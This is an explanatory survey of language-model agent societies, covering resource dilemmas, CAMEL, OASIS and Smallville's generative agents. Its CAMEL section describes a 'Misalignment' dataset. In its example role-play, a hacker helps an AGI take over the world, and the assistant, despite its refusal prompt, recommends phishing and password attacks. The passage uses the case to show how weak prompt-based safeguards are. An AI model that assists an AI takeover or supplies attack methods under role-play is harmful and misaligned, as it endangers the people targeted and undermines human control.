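# Societies of language-model agents: how they cooperate and compete over finite resources

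## What a society of language-model agents consists of

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses the next action or message. An agent society is a group of these agents that interact in a shared world over many steps. Since 2023, researchers have placed these societies in simulated towns, markets and fisheries, and in the video game Minecraft, and have recorded whether the agents share, trade, make rules, fight or use up a resource they all depend on.

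People build these societies for different reasons. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount how social scientists have long used populations of artificial agents to test ideas about human groups where real experiments would be difficult or costly. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that the societies deserve study for their own sake, because AI agents increasingly meet in shared networks and may behave there in ways that don't follow from how each behaves on its own. Finite resources are important in both cases. A finite resource is anything in the world that becomes scarcer for other agents when one agent uses it, whether or not it grows back.

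### The parts

A language model on its own turns text into more text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. Ordinary code around the model, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, builds the text that the model reads, processes the answer and keeps track of the current state. The agent's architecture is the way the harness's pieces (memory, planning, action) fit together.

The prompt is the text that the model reads, and it usually has two parts. In *TerraLingua* (2026), which places agents on a two-dimensional grid, a system prompt describes the world, its physical rules, the kinds of action and the format of a valid reply. A second prompt, new at every step, gives the agent's perceptions, the messages it has received, its memory and the actions currently available to it.

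An agent's memory is stored text, but designs differ in what they store. *The Energy Society* (2026), an experiment on cooperation under survival pressure, keeps a log of actions. In *TerraLingua*, the agent writes itself a note at each step, up to a size limit, and gets it back at the next step. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of grid worlds for testing social behaviour, combines the agent's own notes with a list of rules that the harness maintains from the agent's experience. If rewriting the notes between trials fails, the agent starts the next trial without them. Such details can change how a society behaves. For example, an agent can't respond to a neighbour's overfishing last week if its prompt no longer mentions it.

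The set of actions limits what an agent can do to the world. In *OpenSocialJax*, the model must reply with a single structured object that contains its action, so that the program can read it. A model can write about building a boat, but it can't build one unless the world has an action for that.

The shared world is the program that stores each agent's location and how much of each resource remains, and it enforces some of the rules. In one *OpenSocialJax* world, an agent "zapped" by another returns to a starting point and cannot act for 12 steps, whatever its model writes. Other rules exist only as text that the agents read. In one experiment of *Project Sid* (2024), a Minecraft simulation by the company Altera, a written constitution sets a tax of about 20% of villagers' belongings, but each villager chooses how much to deposit. The villagers can also vote to change the rate. An institution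 is a rule together with the means of making, changing or enforcing it. We can learn more about the agents from text rules than from coded ones, because agents can disobey only the text rules.

The last component is the population, which covers how many agents there are, whether one model or several drive them, and what personalities the prompts assign. *OpenSocialJax* puts five agents, A to E, into a game called Clean Up, each a separate call to the same model. The agents cannot talk to each other or read each other's notes or scores.

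### One agent, one step

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents move around a two-dimensional plane and interact with others nearby. One step runs as follows.

1. The agent observes. The program writes the agent's position, current strategy and total score into the prompt, along with the strategy and relative position of each neighbour.
2. It recalls. The program adds the agent's recent interactions, as many as the experimenter's chosen memory length allows, and its fixed personality traits.
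3. It decides. The model returns a strategy for the next step, a direction and distance to move, and a sentence or so of reasoning.
4. It acts. The program turns the reply into a move and cuts off any movement above the maximum speed.
5. The world updates. Every agent has answered on the basis of the same moment, and the program now applies all the answers together.

Whether agents act in turn or at the same time matters when they take from a shared resource, such as a pond. If they act in turn, an early agent can empty the pond before the others reach it. If they act at the same time, their claims may add up to more than the pond holds, so someone has to write a rule for dividing it.

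*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, condenses such a step into one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $I$ the fixed instructions, $o_t$ the observation and $m_t$ whatever the program has retrieved from memory. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with trained weights $\theta$, which gives a probability for each possible action. The tilde means that the program draws the action at random from those probabilities, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently in two runs. The weights do not change, so an agent can learn during its life in the society only through the text in its prompt.

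### Social dilemmas and shared resources

Agents cooperate when they act for the benefit of the group or of a partner, even if they have to give something up to do so. They compete when each tries to gain in ways that make the others lose. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The fishing scenario is only an illustration. In each cell, the first number is fisher A's payoff and the second is fisher B's.

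| | B holds back | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A takes all it can** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by taking all it can. If B takes all it can, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by taking all it can. The same is true for B, so each fisher does better by taking all it can, whatever the other does. Both therefore end with 1, although each could have had 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either fisher could move from 3 to 4 by taking all it can.

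Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting (making the selfish choice). Greed is a motive when exploiting a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation, and fear is a motive when mutual defection yields more than being the only one to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both (here, 4 against 3 for greed and 1 against 0 for fear). In their version of the Stag Hunt, another classic game, mutual cooperation yields 4 each and exploiting a cooperator yields only 3, so fear is the only motive. Two agents that trust each other can then cooperate without either being tempted to defect. The remedy for defection therefore depends on which game an experiment resembles. Reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agent that is reassured into cooperating can be exploited.

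With more agents, the same trap appears in a common-pool resource, a finite shared resource that is hard to keep anyone from using. Fisheries, grazing land and groundwater are the standard cases. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) state the economic argument that each agent will keep taking as long as its gain from one more unit exceeds its share of the damage. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and each extra fish is worth 1 to the boat that lands it but reduces the value of the fleet's future catch by 3, spread evenly. The boat gains 1 and bears 0.3 of the damage, for a net gain of 0.7. If all ten boats do this, each gains 1 and bears 3. A single owner of the whole fishery would bear the full loss of 3 from each extra fish, and so would leave it in the water.

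A payoff table, however, leaves out several features of real dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues point out that real dilemmas stretch over time, that agents see only part of what is going on, and that cooperation comes in degrees and belongs to a whole course of conduct. In a fishery, for example, no single action counts as cooperating. They define a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps in which long-run policies, rather than single moves, yield payoffs with the structure of a dilemma.

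Failures are also hard to interpret in most experiments with scarce resources. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that in a game of pure cooperation, where no agent ever has a reason to defect, a failure shows that the agents are bad at coordinating. Where individual and group interests conflict, the agents may have failed because they were incompetent or because they correctly worked out that selfishness benefits them individually.

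### Forerunners

Artificial societies with resources that run out are much older than language models. Epstein and Axtell (1996) presented Sugarscape, a simulation of people living on a landscape of sugar, in *Growing Artificial Societies*. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, a later mathematical analysis, describes the version they used to study wealth. It has 250 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each cell has a capacity of zero to four units of sugar and regrows one unit per step. Each agent can see one to six cells away and burns one to four units per step. On its turn, it moves to the richest free cell in sight, takes all the sugar there and burns the amount it needs. If it has no sugar left, it dies and a new agent with random traits replaces it. Because a cell regrows only one unit per step, an agent that burns four has to keep moving or live off its savings.

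These few rules produced unequal wealth. Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies*, rebuilt the model with 50 agents on a smaller grid and tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, to nearly 1, when one agent holds everything. It rose from about 0.22 to 0.42. They then added a rule that made agents take no more sugar than they burned whenever inequality passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, the coefficient settled around that value; with the threshold at 0.2, it ended at 0.27. Epstein and Axtell themselves extended the model with reproduction, combat and a second good, spice, which the agents could trade for sugar. In some runs the population outgrew the land and caused ecological collapse.

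Sugarscape agents can only follow the rules their authors wrote. Reinforcement learning loosened that restriction by letting a program learn through trial and error which actions bring reward. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents this way in a game of collecting apples. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed its rival for a while after two hits, though hitting earned no reward in itself. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals lasted longer.

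Perolat and colleagues used larger groups and apples that regrow faster when other apples remain nearby; a patch picked bare stays bare until the game restarts. For about the first 900 games the agents harvested poorly and the apples lasted. Then the agents became good at harvesting. At the low point they stripped the map by about the middle of each game and collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from about game 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. Fewer agents were then harvesting at any moment, which gave the apples time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. The group escaped the tragedy of the commons through violence, without an agreement, since the agents had no language in which to make one.

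Language models have supplied that language since 2023. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, argued that nobody can write rules for everything that might happen in an open world, and that reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly in adversarial games with a clear reward. A language model has absorbed a wide range of human behaviour from its training text, so it can start bargaining in a world it has never practised in. But it has also very probably read about the tragedy of the commons, which Sugarscape's agents had not, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell a norm that arises among the agents from one that they retrieved from training. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* proves that the long-run pattern in the wealth model does not depend on the starting state, so one long enough run will reveal it. With language models, a small variation in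 one agent may put the whole simulation on a different track, so repeating the runs matters more.

### When a population counts as a society

Lee and colleagues use a demanding definition of a society, which requires a group of agents to have four properties. For each property, they describe a system that lacks it.

*Individualised objectives* means that each agent pursues its own interests, or those of its user, even where these conflict with other agents or with the system. Their counter-example is a software team with a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent. The three do different jobs, but all exist only to get the code written, and none has an interest it could pursue against the others. In the payoff table, the team would have a single payoff, so no dilemma can arise inside it. The objectives need not differ in content. Traders who all want to maximise their own profit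 meet this condition, since each wants the profit for itself.

*Rules and governance* means shared constraints on what agents may do and see, how they settle disputes, and what follows from a violation. Agents that roam the open internet for their users and deal with one another ad hoc lack these constraints. *Autonomy* requires that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. Trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy do not meet this requirement, and Lee and colleagues prefer to describe the firms that run them as the society. *Scale and complexity* requires a large population whose sustained interaction produces patterns that nobody could infer from individual members. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A commercial chatbot that serves billions of people has enough copies, but they form no lasting relations with one another.

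No agent society meets this standard yet, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The standard is a proposal, and its fourth property gives no minimum number of agents, so it is unclear whether thirty would be enough, or a thousand. The five agents in Clean Up would presumably be too few, though five are enough for a social dilemma. The first property matters most for questions about finite resources, because agents with no interests of their own have no reason to compete.

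The field's best-known early systems mostly lack this property too. CAMEL (2023) gives two agents complementary roles and a shared task. Park and colleagues wanted believable behaviour from the 25 inhabitants of a small town, and Lee and colleagues judge that those inhabitants shared cooperative goals. *Project Sid* aimed to measure progress towards a civilisation. In its experiment on professions, all 30 villagers received the same goal, to survive together and build an efficient village, and the report acknowledges that its agents lack robust innate drives such as survival. It does include one small test with a limited supply of food, in which a chef agent fed four hungry characters and favoured those it believed liked the chef best.

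None of the three teams built its system around scarcity, and most experiments that make a resource run out came from other groups. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two of the earlier ones. In Alympics (2023), agents compete over several rounds for water that they need to survive. GovSim (2024) tests whether agents can sustain a shared resource. *The Energy Society* and *OpenSocialJax* followed in 2026.

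## CAMEL: two agents with assigned roles and a common goal

CAMEL is one of the earliest and simplest frameworks for making language-model agents work together. Two agents talk to each other, with no map to move around and nothing to own. A chatbot needs a person to keep guiding it, and someone who knows nothing about trading software, for example, will guide it badly. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked whether a second chatbot could do the guiding.

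### From an idea to a pair of agents

A person supplies a rough idea and two roles. In the main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. The person doesn't need to know how to build the bot.

A separate language-model agent, the task specifier, then turns the idea into a concrete task. For the trading bot, it proposed a program that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trades on the results. Li and colleagues added this step because chat agents usually need a concrete task, which non-experts may find hard to write. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which reuses CAMEL's prompts, makes the step optional.

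Next, the program gives each of two chat models a system prompt with the task and its role. One model plays the stock trader and is called the "AI user". It plans the work and gives instructions to the other model, the "AI assistant", which plays the programmer and carries them out. The person takes no further part.

### The loop, with the trading bot

Write $I_t$ for the user's instruction in round $t$, $S_t$ for the assistant's solution and $M_t$ for the history of the conversation so far. $U$ and $A$ are the user and assistant agents, each a model with its system prompt. Then:

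$$M_t = \{(I_0, S_0), \dots, (I_t, S_t)\}$$

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

In round 0, the trader's instruction $I_0$ is to install the necessary Python libraries. The programmer's solution $S_0$ lists them with the commands to install them, and $M_0$ contains that one pair. The trader reads $M_0$ and writes $I_1$, an instruction to import the libraries. The programmer reads $M_0$ and $I_1$ and writes the code, $S_1$. The program adds the new pair to the history, which is now $M_1$, and the trader's next instruction, $I_2$, is to set up access to Twitter's data.

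The trader gives 14 instructions, the last for a function that continuously monitors social media and trades on what it finds, and then declares the task complete. But the code would crash, because the programmer defined two functions named `execute_trade`, the first taking three inputs and the second seven. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one, and the final function still calls `execute_trade` with three inputs. The agents could only exchange text, so neither could have caught the error by running the program.

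The trader's declaration is the intended way for a conversation to end. The program also stops it if:

- the user gives no instruction for three rounds;
- the assistant gives the user an instruction;
- either agent reaches the model's limit on text length;
- the conversation reaches 40 messages.

The cap on messages is meant to limit cost. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the total cost grows with the square of its length.

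### Which prompt lines answer which failures

Li and colleagues call their technique inception prompting. People write prompts only at the start, for the task specifier and the two agents, and then the agents prompt each other. The team worded much of these initial prompts to address four failures they saw in the agents' conversations.

| Failure | What happens | Wording that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
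| Role flipping | The assistant starts giving orders and the user may follow them | "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" |
| Repeated instructions | The assistant returns the instruction as its answer | No dedicated line; the nearest is the rule that replies must start with "Solution:" |
| Empty replies | The assistant promises to write a script and writes none | Solutions must be specific, preferably with implementations and examples |
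| Endless loops | The agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye | The user must send a fixed end-of-task marker when the task is done |

The assistant must also end each solution with "Next request" to prompt another instruction. In one endless loop of goodbyes, the assistant remarked that the two agents seemed to be stuck, but both then continued saying goodbye.

The prompts reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. In the main set of conversations, most often the conversation ended when the assistant gave an instruction, which means the roles had flipped. Li and colleagues then ran an ablation in which they removed the required "Solution:" and "Next request". More conversations reached the end-of-task marker and fewer ended in flipped roles, but empty replies became much more common. Adding a planner that split the task into subtasks had the same mixed effect. More end-of-task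 markers may not mean more finished work, since the trading-bot conversation also ended with one.

Li and colleagues also removed most of the rules about format and conduct from the prompts, leaving the roles, the task and the shared goal. GPT-4, then OpenAI's stronger model, chose solutions from the full prompts in 75% of comparisons and from the shortened prompts in 25%.

Newer models than the one CAMEL used still confuse their roles. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents shared tasks in an online role-playing game, with each task lasting more than 50 rounds. The best of four models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, completed 52.0% of the tasks, and role confusion was among the systematic failures. These tasks are far harder than a two-agent chat, and several of the models were the smaller ones in their makers' ranges, so we can't infer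 how often a current model would flip roles in CAMEL itself.

### The optional critic

A third agent, the critic, can join the conversation. The user agent proposes several instructions and the critic selects one, then the assistant proposes several solutions and the critic selects again. Li and colleagues compare this to tree search, in which a program explores branching options and keeps the promising ones. The critic uses a written criterion, such as "improving the task performance", instead of a numerical score. A person can also act as the critic, which restores some of the human control that the framework otherwise removes.

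In one example, a postdoc and a PhD student draft a research proposal while a professor acts as critic. The professor picks a review of background research from three options for the first step and rejects another as too narrow.

The current CAMEL software still includes the critic. CAMEL-AI's *Critic Agents and Tree Search* reports some gains from it but notes that self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common, remains a strong alternative for many tasks.

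### The 2023 evaluation

Li and colleagues tested whether two agents produced better solutions than one call to the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. They randomly drew 100 general tasks and 100 programming tasks from their datasets. GPT-4 condensed each CAMEL conversation into a single answer so that the format would not reveal its source. Human judges then compared this answer with the single-call answer without knowing which was which, and gave 453 responses. They judged only the general tasks, because code is hard to assess without running it. GPT-4 judged both sets.

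| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Single answer preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| General | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

When the single call included an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 still preferred CAMEL in 68% of cases, against 28%.

These results come from an early 2023 model, and even for that model they don't isolate the value of a second agent. CAMEL called the model many times while the baseline called it once, and GPT-4, a stronger model, rewrote only CAMEL's answer. The judges may also have favored longer answers, a bias that Li and colleagues acknowledge. One sample task was to design a tool that suggests cuts in film footage. CAMEL's answer has pages of code for extracting frames and tracking faces, but none of it suggests a cut. The baseline's answer is a short,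 generic outline. A fairer test would give one agent the same number of turns and have GPT-4 rewrite its answer too.

### The datasets

The framework also produces training data cheaply, since a model can invent the roles and tasks as well as carry them out. Li and colleagues released five datasets:

- **AI Society** has 25,000 conversations, from 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pairing.
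- **Code** pairs a programmer with someone from another field. Li, in *Building AI Society with Agents*, gives its make-up as 20 programming languages, 50 fields and 50 tasks, which would make 50,000 combinations.
- **Math** has 50,000 problems with solutions, all written by GPT-4.
- **Science** has 20,000 problems each in physics, chemistry and biology, made the same way.
- **Misalignment** simulates malicious uses. In a published example of harmful role-playing, a hacker helps an artificial general intelligence take control of the world.

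The hacker example shows the risk of relying on prompts for safety. CAMEL's standard assistant prompt includes an order to decline instructions on moral or legal grounds. The hacker conversation follows the same format, but the assistant never declines. It recommends phishing and password attacks, and the conversation ends only when it reaches its length limit.

Li and colleagues used the other four datasets to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original's on all 120 test questions. The gain was much smaller on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs the code a model writes. The trained model solved 14.0% of its problems on the first attempt, up from 10.5%, while gpt-3.5-turbo solved 69.4%.

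### What kind of cooperation this is

Li and colleagues wrote in both system prompts that the agents "share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task", so cooperation is an assumption of the experiment. A real trader and programmer could disagree about the fee, the deadline or who owns the code. The two agents have nothing to gain from such a dispute because, like the planner, executor and reviewer in Lee and colleagues' software team, they have no individual objectives.

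The prompts also put the user in charge. The assistant must follow the user's orders unless it cannot comply or has moral or legal reasons to refuse. CAMEL tests whether two agents can keep to a fixed division of labour over many turns. All four failures in the table of prompt lines are failures of coordination, and none involves one agent gaining at the other's expense.

Nothing in the task is scarce either. The closest thing to a finite resource is the limit on text length, since a long block of code leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. Reaching this limit was the most common reason Code conversations ended. But neither agent benefits from using up the space, and the prompts don't mention the limit.

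CAMEL therefore can't show how agents resolve a conflict of interest. Researchers could easily add one, for example by paying the programmer for each instruction out of a fixed budget that the trader wants to keep. Even then, a friendly settlement might result more from the model's training to be polite than from bargaining. Li and colleagues suggested competition between agents as future work.

### From two agents to a million: OASIS

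The project has since grown into an open-source research organisation, CAMEL-AI, which aims to find "scaling laws of agents" that describe how agents' abilities change with their number, their environment and their capacity to learn from experience. The existence of such laws is still a hypothesis. The group's code collection includes CRAB, a benchmark that tests agents in different computing environments, and a study of whether agents reproduce human trust.

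CAMEL's largest society is *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit. It takes the core of its agents from CAMEL but drops the assigned partner and the shared task. At each step, the program activates agents at random, with probabilities based on how active each one typically is at that hour. A recommender system chooses the posts they see. Each active agent reads those posts and its memory, then picks from up to 21 actions, such as liking, following, commenting or doing nothing. The program records the results, which affect what other agents see later.

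For Reddit, the recommender ranks each post by a "hot score":

$$h = \log_{10}(\max(|u-d|, 1)) + \text{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

$u$ and $d$ are the post's upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post that is 12.5 hours newer needs only a tenth of the net upvotes to rank equally. Only the top posts reach an agent, so each post shown takes the place of another. This makes attention a finite resource in OASIS, though the agents don't need it to survive.

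Yang and colleagues compared the simulation with real data, mostly using Llama 3 8B, a small model. When they replayed how 198 real posts had spread on X, the error was about 30%, and the simulated chains of reposts were too short. They also gave some Reddit comments an initial dislike. Human users had tended to push the scores of such comments back up, but the agents tended to add more dislikes. If agents copy one another this readily in a fishery, the first few catches, whether modest or greedy, could strongly influence later ones.

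The largest OASIS run had a million ordinary agents and 196 with many followers, and took up to a week on 24 data-centre graphics processors. False news stories prompted more related posts than the true versions on all four topics tested. The number of agents overstates how much activity there was. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that not all agents are active all the time. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each of the 60 steps, so about 10,000 were active per step. If the draws were independent, about 55% of the million never acted.

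CAMEL-AI has also built Matrix, a commercial-style simulation product, on top of OASIS and describes it in *Project OASIS*. Other researchers adapt OASIS to narrower questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) keeps the simulator's machinery for running agents and storing their memories, but the agents cannot write new posts. They can only like, comment, repost and follow in response to a fixed pool of posts, because the study examines how they react to content, not how they influence one another.

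## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning in a town of twenty-five

CAMEL's two agents existed only for one conversation. Park and colleagues wanted characters that could live through several days, remember whom they had met and act accordingly. They built Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with houses, a college dorm, a café, a bar, a park and shops. Its 25 inhabitants all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the same model CAMEL used.

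Each agent starts with a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and knows some of his neighbours but has not met others. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories.

### The memory stream

From then on, the program adds whatever the agent perceives to a list called the memory stream. Each entry has a short text and the times when the program created it and last retrieved it. Typical entries are "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". Agents perceive only what is within a set distance, so their knowledge of a place can go out of date after they leave.

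The list soon grows too long for the prompt. Summarising all of it produced bland answers. When asked what she was passionate about, Isabella, who runs the café, talked about collaborations and cleanliness. The program therefore scores the entries on three measures and selects those that best suit the agent's current situation.

- **Recency** is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Each retrieval makes a memory recent again.
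- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the program stores the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- **Relevance** compares the memory with the current situation. The model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the program takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

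The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1\,\widehat{\text{recency}} + \alpha_2\,\widehat{\text{importance}} + \alpha_3\,\widehat{\text{relevance}}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and put as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as would fit. Other developers have borrowed the method. Mesa-LLM, a current simulation library, copies the rescaling step in its episodic memory module (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*).

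### Working the score for three memories

Suppose Isabella is about to cook breakfast and has only three memories. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the raw value followed by the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 0.951 → 0 | 2 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 1 | 1.20 |
| Maria agreed to help decorate for the party | 2 | 0.990 → 0.89 | 6 → 1 | 0.30 → 0 | **1.89** |
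| Isabella wiped the counter | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

The program retrieves the memory about the party first and the one about the empty refrigerator last, though only the refrigerator matters for breakfast. Much of the problem comes from the rescaling, which stretches a difference of less than 5% between the three raw recency values across the whole range from 0 to 1.

Adding a dull fourth memory can change the order. Suppose it is 48 hours old, with importance 1 and relevance 0.30. It scores 0 itself, but it lowers the minimum recency to 0.786, which raises the refrigerator's rescaled recency from 0 to 0.79 and its total to 1.99. The party memory now scores 1.98 and drops to second place.

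A real memory stream has far more entries, and several usually fit into the prompt, so the effect would rarely be this stark. But an agent can still record a shortage and later act on a prompt that doesn't mention it. A model is likely to rate routine observations, such as a slightly smaller catch than yesterday's, as unimportant.

Models now accept much longer prompts, which eases the problem. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, re-ran the town on GPT-4.1-mini. For interviews with the agents, they gave the model up to 1,000 raw memory entries instead of a summary of a few retrieved ones, because the summaries often left out critical information.

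### Reflection

An agent can't conclude much from raw observations alone. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated sociology student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often, even though the two only ever saw each other in passing.

The program therefore has each agent reflect from time to time. It adds up the importance scores of the latest events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150. Seventy-six events rated 2 would be enough, or nineteen rated 8. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day. A reflection has four steps:

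1. The program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
2. It uses each question as a query to retrieve relevant memories, including earlier reflections.
3. The model draws five insights from them and cites the memories that support each one.
4. The program stores the insights in the memory stream, with links to their evidence.

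One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Later reflections can build on such insights, so the agent's ideas about itself form a tree with observations at the bottom. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

### Planning and reacting

A model that chooses one action at a time can produce a day that makes no sense, even when each action is sensible for its hour. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

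To plan an agent's day, the model first divides it into five to eight broad blocks, based on a summary of the agent and of its previous day. It then splits the blocks into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The program leaves the fine detail until shortly before the agent needs it, because plans often change. The program also stores the plan in the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve it like any other memory.

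At every time step, the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just perceived or continue with its plan. In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program retrieves John's memories of Eddy, including that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks. The model suggests that John ask about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation one line at a time, using each speaker's memories of the other.

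To carry out an agent's action, the program prompts the model to choose a place the agent knows, then a room, then an object. An ordinary path-finding algorithm moves the agent there. The program then prompts the model for the object's new state. If Isabella makes an espresso, for example, the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

### The controlled test

Park and colleagues tested the architecture by interviewing agents at the end of a two-day run. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The full architecture answered them, as did three ablated versions that lacked some or all of the memory stream. A fifth set of answers came from crowdworkers, a different one for each agent, who watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memories and replied in character.

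Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent. For one question from each category, they ranked the five answers by how believable they were. The researchers turned these rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Condition | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
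| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

If the team used TrueSkill's usual settings, the full architecture would beat the version without reflection in about 70% of comparisons, and the version without memory, reflection or planning in a little over 90%. Every pair of conditions showed a statistically significant difference except the crowdworkers and that last version. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers were a weak baseline. Four of the 25 sets of human answers were so poor that other workers had to redo them.

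The ablations tested how well agents answered questions, and are much weaker evidence of how they would behave in the town. Every version drew on memories that the full architecture had built up over the two days, and no ablated agent was run in Smallville. Park and colleagues argue that the test therefore understates the differences, because a weaker agent would also have formed worse memories. This is plausible, but they chose not to run those simulations, since each would have taken its own course and been hard to compare. As a result, we don't know whether a town without reflection would have held a party.

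Even agents with the full architecture made mistakes. Tom knew that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the Valentine's Day party, but he wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved only one of the two memories he needed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the 18th-century economist that could only have come from the model's training.

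### What believability measures

Park and colleagues follow a tradition in which a believable agent gives an illusion of life, as a Disney character does. Their evaluators judged whether an answer fitted the character they had just watched. This is a reasonable test for a game, and it detects agents that forget their friends or contradict their own plans.

The human evaluation can't establish that a real person would have acted the same way. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 35 simulations, points out that this would require comparing the agent with the specific person it models, but the agent Klaus has no real counterpart. The review classes human judgement as a subjective form of validation. Rankings are also relative, so the best of five answers may still be a poor one.

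In Stanford HAI's *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*, Park argues that believable individuals should also behave like humans as a group. I put less weight on this inference than on the test itself, because small errors that a reader forgives in one character can matter a lot when 25 characters share them.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) make the same objection more generally in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. Convincing dialogue doesn't show that a model makes decisions as people do, and a simulation that only looks right may fail when conditions change. If fish became scarce, for example, ten believable simulated fishers might deplete the stock or conserve it, and interviewing them about their weekday routines wouldn't tell us which.

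### The two-day run

The 25 agents also lived together for two game days without intervention. Park and colleagues tracked two pieces of news, each known to one agent at the start: Sam was running for mayor, and Isabella was planning a Valentine's Day party.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 | 8 |
| Agents who knew of Isabella's party | 1 | 13 |
| Network density | 0.167 | 0.74 |

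Network density is the share of all possible pairs of agents who know of each other. Twenty-five agents form 300 possible pairs, and the number who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222. The researchers checked the agents' claims against their memories. No agent had made up its knowledge of the party or the candidacy, and only 6 of 453 answers about knowing other agents were false.

Five of the 12 agents who heard about the party from others attended. Three of the seven absentees cited other commitments; Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

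The researchers had written several parts of this story in advance:

- Sam's candidacy was in his starting memories.
- Isabella began with the intention to hold the party at Hobbs Cafe on 14 February, from 5 to 7 p.m.
- Maria's biography gave her a crush on Klaus.
- The biographies also set out who already knew whom.

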